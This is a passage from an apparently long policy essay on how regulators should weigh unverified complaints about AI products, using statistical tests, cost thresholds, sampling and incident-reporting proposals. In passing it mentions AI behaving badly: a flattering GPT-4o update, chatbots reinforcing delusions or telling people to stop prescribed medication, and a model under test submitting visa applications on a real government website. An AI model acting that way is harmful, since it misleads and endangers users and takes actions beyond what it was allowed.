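That figure ignores sampling error. With 200 complaints, the 95% interval for the minors' share is about 14.5% to 25.5%, and the lower end gives a minimum relative risk of 0.9. With 2,000 complaints, the minimum rises to about 1.14. The agency would also have to set its factor below 2.5, because the test can't reliably detect a share that only equals its limit. With a factor of 2 and no other groups to watch, the betting-style test would need roughly 400 complaints, even with ideal stakes.

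The developer knows how many users it has and their stated ages, but the public usually doesn't. If many teenagers claim to be adults and minors are really 12% of users, the minimum relative risk falls from 1.25 to 0.83, which is no evidence of extra harm. User counts may also mismeasure exposure if minors spend twice as long on the chatbot as adults.

Driverless cars are an exception because California publishes the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses those records to calculate incident rates. Without such figures for deepfakes, the paper estimated exposure from the stars programmers gave eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

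**Differences in reporting.** The limit of 1.25 in the paper's example looks optimistic. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, found that complaints per fraud victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rose from 0% to 100%. An area with no Black residents would therefore produce about 2.6 times as many complaints per victim as an area with only Black residents. The limit $b$ compares a group with the average, so it need not cover this whole gap, but 2 would be safer than 1.25. In the chatbot example, a limit of 3 would remove the evidence of extra harm.

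An agency can sometimes measure differences in how readily people report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) does this using repeated reports about the same fallen or damaged tree in New York. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people nearby report it. People reported similar problems about three times as quickly in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. The same method could work for a chatbot failure that many people see, but not for one in a private conversation that only one person sees.

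The groups don't have to be demographic. The paper suggests comparing batches of a medicine, and an AI agency could compare versions of a model. If the developer had assigned users to versions at random, and users didn't know which version they had, the users of each version should be about equally ready to complain and equally likely to have fallen ill anyway. This would remove the two main objections to the test.

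The test assumes that complaints are independent, so a campaign can easily trigger a false alarm. Suppose an agency has just started watching ten groups of chatbot users, including minors, with a factor of 2 and an α of 0.1. Nine complaints in a row about minors would set off the alarm. If complaints were independent and 16% of them concerned minors, the highest share the test allows, the chance that any given nine would all concern minors is about 1 in 15 million. But one email from a parents' group could produce nine such complaints in an afternoon, and all nine could be true even if minors were at no greater risk than anyone else.

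The guarantee holds even if the complaints aren't perfectly independent, as long as the next complaint, given all the earlier ones, has at most a 16% chance of concerning a minor. A campaign raises that chance, and so can a news story about teenagers and chatbots. If staff can identify complaints with a common source, counting them as one removes much of the problem.

### Aggregated individual reporting

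The test needs a steady supply of complaints about one product, which few public systems collect for AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which Dai and three colleagues revised in June 2026, proposes such a system. People affected by a particular AI product report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

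Testing unverified complaints statistically could catch harm that builds up across many people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied criteria for escalating AI incidents to ten cases and concluded that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 tend to overlook such harm.

It matters who runs the system. A developer has the usage data and can fix the product, but it can ignore or hide the results. A hospital or other business customer can change how its staff use the product and pressure the developer. A government agency or charity is more independent, but it may know little beyond what the reports contain, and a charity may run out of money. According to the proposal, people may also try to game the system or may not bother to report.

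Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a real example at a large US hospital system, where doctors used an AI tool to write notes from their conversations with patients. Doctors could comment on each note in the app. They were unusually well placed to judge the notes because they could compare them with what they remembered of the conversations.

Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the tool for 50,123 appointments. Only 55 of them left written comments, 467 in all. The researchers removed 77 comments that did not concern safety, and 18.5% of the rest were about medication errors, such as wrong names or doses. In other comments, doctors said the tool had invented diagnoses or left out discussions of surgical risks. In a separate survey, some doctors using other companies' tools described similar errors, while others said the tools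 helped them avoid mistakes.

The comments show that doctors noticed potentially dangerous errors, but not how common the errors were. The other 415 doctors may have seen none, or may have corrected them without commenting. One doctor left 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Another group of comments, 17% of those about safety, concerned sleep medicine and seemed to come largely from one specialist, so they don't show that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine. When the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, the sleep-medicine group shrank but did not disappear.

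An agency could also start with public posts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using a sequential test to look for growth in a topic over time instead of differences between groups. The test would have detected an increase in posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist by October 29, 2024, about six months before the flattering GPT-4o update drew wide attention to the chatbot's effects on users.

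That alarm would have been about a change in how people used ChatGPT, not about harm. About 20% of the posts about therapy were personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped. Dai and her colleagues chose to track therapy after its importance had become clear, as they had with myocarditis. The result also depended on how the software sorted posts into topics. When the software used topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alarm about therapy, because those topics did not capture how people later wrote about it.

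## How much weight should a complaint get, and for which decision?

A statistical alarm can give an agency reason to think harm is more likely, but whether it is likely enough to justify acting depends on which step the agency is considering and how serious a mistake in either direction would be.

### A threshold for each step

Let $C_1$ be the cost of acting against a harmless system, and $C_2$ the cost of failing to act against a harmful one. If the probability of real harm is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_1$ and not acting has an expected cost of $pC_2$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

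$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses it as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With $B$ as $C_2$ and $H$ as $C_1$, the two formulas are the same. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

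Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Suppose that sending a company an information request costs 1 if its product is harmless, and that not sending it costs 99 if the product is harmful. The request is then worthwhile at any probability above 1%. For a suspension, suppose the costs are 60 and 40, where the 40 covers only the harm that a suspension would prevent while the inquiry continues. The threshold is then 60%. (All these costs are invented.)

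In the earlier example of five complaints, the probability of harm was about 3% if there was a 10% chance that the complaints had a common source, and 71% if the agency could rule out a common source.

| Step | Probability of harm | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 3% | 0.97 | 2.97 | Ask |
| Information request | 71% | 0.29 | 70.3 | Ask |
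| Suspension | 3% | 58.2 | 1.2 | Don't suspend |
| Suspension | 71% | 17.4 | 28.4 | Suspend |

The case against suspending at 3% is solid, since suspension would be justified only if missing the harm were more than 32 times as bad as a mistaken suspension. The case for suspending at 71% is much weaker. It depends on the agency having ruled out a common source, and it would fail if $C_2$ were 20 instead of 40, because the threshold would then be 75%.

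An agency can usually check a complaint before deciding whether to act on it. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980 for similar decisions in medicine, with two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor does nothing. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without further tests. In between, the doctor orders a test. Most serious complaints about AI probably fall in this middle range, where an agency would check before deciding.

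A test is only useful if its result could change the decision. If the company's answer would reveal a real harm only half the time, the loss from not asking falls from 99 to about 50, and the threshold for making the request doubles to 2%.

Doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often differ from the ones they apply in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. A regulator would make a similar mistake by finding a complaint more credible just because it alleges a death. The alleged death belongs in $C_2$, and $p$ should rise only if something in the account makes the claim more likely to be true.

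### Severity, reversibility and growth

In the suspension example, doubling the severity of the harm raises $C_2$ from 40 to 80 and lowers the threshold from 60% to 43%. Making the suspension easier to reverse also lowers the threshold. If the agency could lift it within days of seeing clean logs, $C_1$ might fall from 60 to 20, which would lower the threshold to 33% with $C_2$ still at 40.

It also matters whether the harm itself can be undone, because if it can't, a later remedy won't make up for waiting. Gomez and colleagues ask separately whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical system, and repair the effects on society. They also want severity scores to reflect who is affected, since a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis.

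Fast growth is a better reason to check a complaint quickly, or to pause new sign-ups, than to suspend a product. If use doubles every month, a three-month wait exposes people to about 3.4 times as much use as it would if use held steady. But a three-month suspension would also take away 3.4 times as much use, so the possible harm from waiting and the loss from suspending may rise together, leaving the threshold for suspension unchanged. Pausing sign-ups limits the number of people at risk without cutting off existing users.

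Some harms have no clear beginning or end, such as distress among a small share of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users. Such harm is always present, so a rule triggered by its presence would apply permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when its rate changes abnormally instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Publicity can double the number of complaints overnight, so complaints alone can't establish that rate, and the developer would have to measure it continuously.

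### Checking a random sample

An agency with 300 complaints about one product can estimate how many are sound by checking a random sample. Suppose it investigates 30 and finds that 12 are sound. The estimated share of sound complaints is then 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%, so probably between about 74 and 173 of the 300 are sound. If each check takes a day, the sample takes 30 working days, while checking every complaint would take 300.

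Checking 100 complaints and confirming 40 would narrow the interval to about 31% to 50%. The interval would be a little over half as wide, but checking would take more than three times the work and would seldom change the decision.

The 40% helps the agency estimate how many of the unchecked complaints are sound and how much weight to give the next one of the same kind. It isn't the probability that the product is harmful, so the agency shouldn't compare it with the 60% threshold for a suspension. If the logs confirm that a chatbot told 12 people to stop taking prescribed medication, the agency can be almost certain that the chatbot does this, even though the other 18 complaints failed.

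Whoever checks the complaints first needs to define "hold up." For a chatbot, it could mean that the conversation took place and that the chatbot wrote what the person says it did. Whether the advice caused an illness is a separate question that 30 phone calls won't answer.

Some complaints will be impossible to check. If the agency could not reach the people who made 6 of the 18 complaints that failed the check, the share of valid complaints in the sample is between 40% and 60%, even before allowing for sampling error. The agency should also look at every complaint that alleges a death or similarly serious harm, because a random sample of 30 out of 300 has a 90% chance of missing any particular complaint.

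The share can also change quickly. The curl project's confirmation rate fell from about 15% to 5% and then recovered within about a year, so an agency that relied on an old sample could badly misjudge new complaints.

### What to ask an AI company for

| Request | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The original log, including saved instructions | What the chatbot wrote and what the user had asked for | It may contain very private material, and the company may soon delete it |
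| The model version, its settings and recent changes | Whether other users had the same product | The company may have changed it several times since |
| Reruns of the conversation on that version | Whether the fault recurs, and roughly how often | 300 runs without a fault show only that the rate is probably below 1% |
| Usage figures by week, age group and purpose | How many people were exposed | Companies consider them commercially sensitive |

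Before deciding whether to read the log, the agency should tell the company to preserve it. If the user agrees to share the conversation, privacy is much less of an obstacle. In the Utah case, the mother made the complaint but the conversations were her son's, so the agency would need his consent or a legal order.

For AI agents, which act as well as write text, a transcript may not be enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of what the agent did and of any changes to its task or permissions. It also recommends keeping records of the company's own decisions, such as who approved a change after release and which safeguards were in place. The logs can show what went wrong, and the approval records can show whether someone at the company had accepted the risk.

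*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists usage data that governments could request, including the size of the user base, total use, and what people use the system for, such as therapy or screening job applicants. An agency could ask for this data regularly, so that when complaints arrive it can compare their number with the number of users or the amount of use.

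The regulator should also ask how many similar complaints the company has received. In a European Commission poll cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider and 26% to the manufacturer, but 10% to a government agency. Companies can't rely on automated monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

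### Three positions on when to act

Gomez and colleagues argue for acting on serious allegations before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. They would immediately escalate reports of AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer losing control of a model.

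The main objection is that anyone can allege a catastrophe. If the alleged severity sets $C_2$, a complaint that describes a terrible enough harm can justify almost any step, and developers may drop useful products to avoid that risk. A small company with one product might not survive even a brief suspension.

Gomez and colleagues' proposal largely avoids this problem, because their list is short and most of its entries leave evidence that a developer could check within hours. Escalation also means international coordination, which is far short of a ban. When they applied the scheme to an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, they discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Their argument supports alerting other authorities before anyone is hurt, but not suspending a product because of an unsupported accusation.

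Some people think regulators should require verified incidents before they act. The American Financial Services Association's remark that a complaint is a claim and not a finding expresses this view, although the association was arguing about publication. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 come close to it in their rules for developers' reports. Gomez and colleagues point out that both laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Supporters can fairly say that waiting for confirmation protects companies from rumour and keeps a small agency from wasting its time.

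But the company often has the only evidence that could verify the complaint. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, calls the same problem in American lawsuits a "classic catch-22", because many valid cases will fail if people must prove their claim before they can see the other side's documents. Harm also continues while regulators wait for verification, as it did for years with General Motors' ignition switches.

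A defender of verification could reply that an agency should have its own access to logs, which would let it verify complaints in days. That would remove most of the objection, but the agency would still be using unverified complaints to decide which logs to open, so the verification requirement would apply only to what it does after opening them.

**Complaints should start inquiries but not remedies.** Drug regulators and the FTC already treat most complaints roughly this way. Kaplow's analysis supports separating the two decisions. Continuing a case deters harmful conduct, but it also costs money and discourages some harmless conduct. Kaplow's later paper, *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, finds that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the best rule for imposing liability at the end, so a regulator can't simply lower the final standard of proof for the early stage.

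However, an inquiry can itself harm a company. Kaplow notes that companies may abandon a merger when an agency asks for more information or challenges it, before any court has ruled, and that continuing an investigation can destroy a business even when the case has no merit. The burden is heaviest for small developers. If the burden of answering a request is 10 on the earlier scale for a start-up, instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and a 3% probability no longer justifies the request. The threshold rises further if the start-up has few users, because there is less harm to prevent.

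The agency can reduce that burden by asking for less. A start-up would need an afternoon to provide one log and a version number, whereas the demands the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic in October were each more than 50 pages long.

The other objection is that people may be hurt while the inquiry continues. Pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports was a good decision, and a strict ban on remedies during an inquiry would have ruled it out.

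The best default for AI is to let complaints start inquiries but not remedies, with an exception for short, reversible restrictions. An agency should be able to impose one when the alleged harm is grave, at least one log or other record supports the allegation, and users can manage without the product for a while. Permanent measures should wait for verified incidents or a test that reproduces the fault.

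### Proposals for collecting reports about AI

Two publications propose ways to collect better information. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) borrows the idea of adverse-event reporting from medicine. It argues that testing before release can't find every risk, and that governments can build a reporting system gradually without a large new agency. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed design based on existing systems for medicine, transport and digital security.

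The second group, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, focuses on outsiders who find flaws by using or testing a model. They currently either email the developer and hear nothing or shame the company on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

| | Adverse-event reporting | Flaw disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What it would collect | Severe events from major developers, by law; less severe harms from users and businesses, voluntarily | Standard reports of flaws, with the details needed to reproduce them |
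| Who would check | Existing agencies for each sector, with help from academics | Mainly the developer; others could repeat the test |
| What would follow | Investigations, warnings or recalls under existing laws, and new laws if reports reveal gaps | A fix by the developer, which a public clearing house would track and share with makers of similar models |
| Protection for people and companies that report | Limited immunity for prompt, honest reports without wilful negligence | Protection from lawsuits and account bans for good-faith testing |

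Flaw reports are easier to verify than adverse-event reports, because anyone with the same model can try to reproduce the fault. A flaw report can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not whether anyone followed it. Adverse-event reports describe what happened to real people, but they have the same weaknesses as drug reports. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the reports won't show how large a risk is without usage figures, and that people can report only what they recognise as an event. An agency could use both together by looking for a flaw report that matches a complaint, or by asking outside testers to try to reproduce what the complaint describes.

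Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to start with a few clearly defined, severe events, so that weak reports don't overwhelm agencies. This is sensible for a new system, but it leaves cases like the one in Utah to voluntary reporting, and there may be nobody with a duty to follow them up. Their plan to send reports to existing agencies would help only if one of those agencies accepts responsibility for chatbots that affect users' mental health.

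The immunity is harder to reconcile with complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that few systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because companies won't volunteer reports that lead to fines. American pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes the names of those who report. The programme has received more than two million reports. When the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. An AI regulator could keep a similar no-blame channel for near misses, separate from complaints. It should still be able to investigate an incident that a complaint reveals, even if the company has already reported it through that channel.

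Recent American measures focus on what developers report. A House bill introduced in June would make developers of the most advanced models disclose dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). They would have seven days to report an incident and could face fines of up to $2 million (InternetUA, *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). As of mid-September, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

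The White House has moved faster. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. The administration's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An official is now designing the reporting process.

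### Safeguards

An agency should publish its criteria for deciding which complaints to pursue, such as severity, independence and whether records exist. It shouldn't publish a fixed number of complaints that triggers action, because campaigns and companies could both exploit it.

The company should see the allegation and have a chance to answer before the agency imposes a restriction, or immediately afterwards in an emergency. The complainant should also see the answer, since they may be able to show that it is wrong. The company's answer alone should not block a restriction. Carmakers under investigation by NHTSA have denied defects, and one later recalled cars for the exact problem the agency had identified.

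Deadlines protect both the complainant and the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests giving companies between 24 hours and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. An agency could set itself similar limits for a first look at a complaint. NHTSA has routinely missed its own deadlines, so missing one needs to have consequences. A temporary restriction could lapse automatically unless the agency renews it and explains why. If a company deletes a log after the agency has asked for it, the agency could treat the deletion as evidence for the complaint.

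Staff should also record why they close a case. NHTSA's panel left no written reasons for rejecting the air-bag investigation in 2007, so nobody could check its reasoning later. A sentence or two would be enough for most complaints.

A reviewer from outside the agency should check for both sound complaints the agency dismissed and unsound ones it acted on, because regulators may prefer not to hear about problems that make them look bad. Suppose the agency closes 2,000 complaints in a year and the reviewer reopens a random 100. If 5 of them are sound, the agency has probably missed about 100 sound complaints, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 220.

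The reviewer should also count how often the agency's inquiries and restrictions turned out to be unnecessary, but a low number isn't always good. If the agency sends an information request whenever the probability of harm is above 1%, most requests should uncover no harm. An agency whose requests nearly always uncover harm is probably sending too few.
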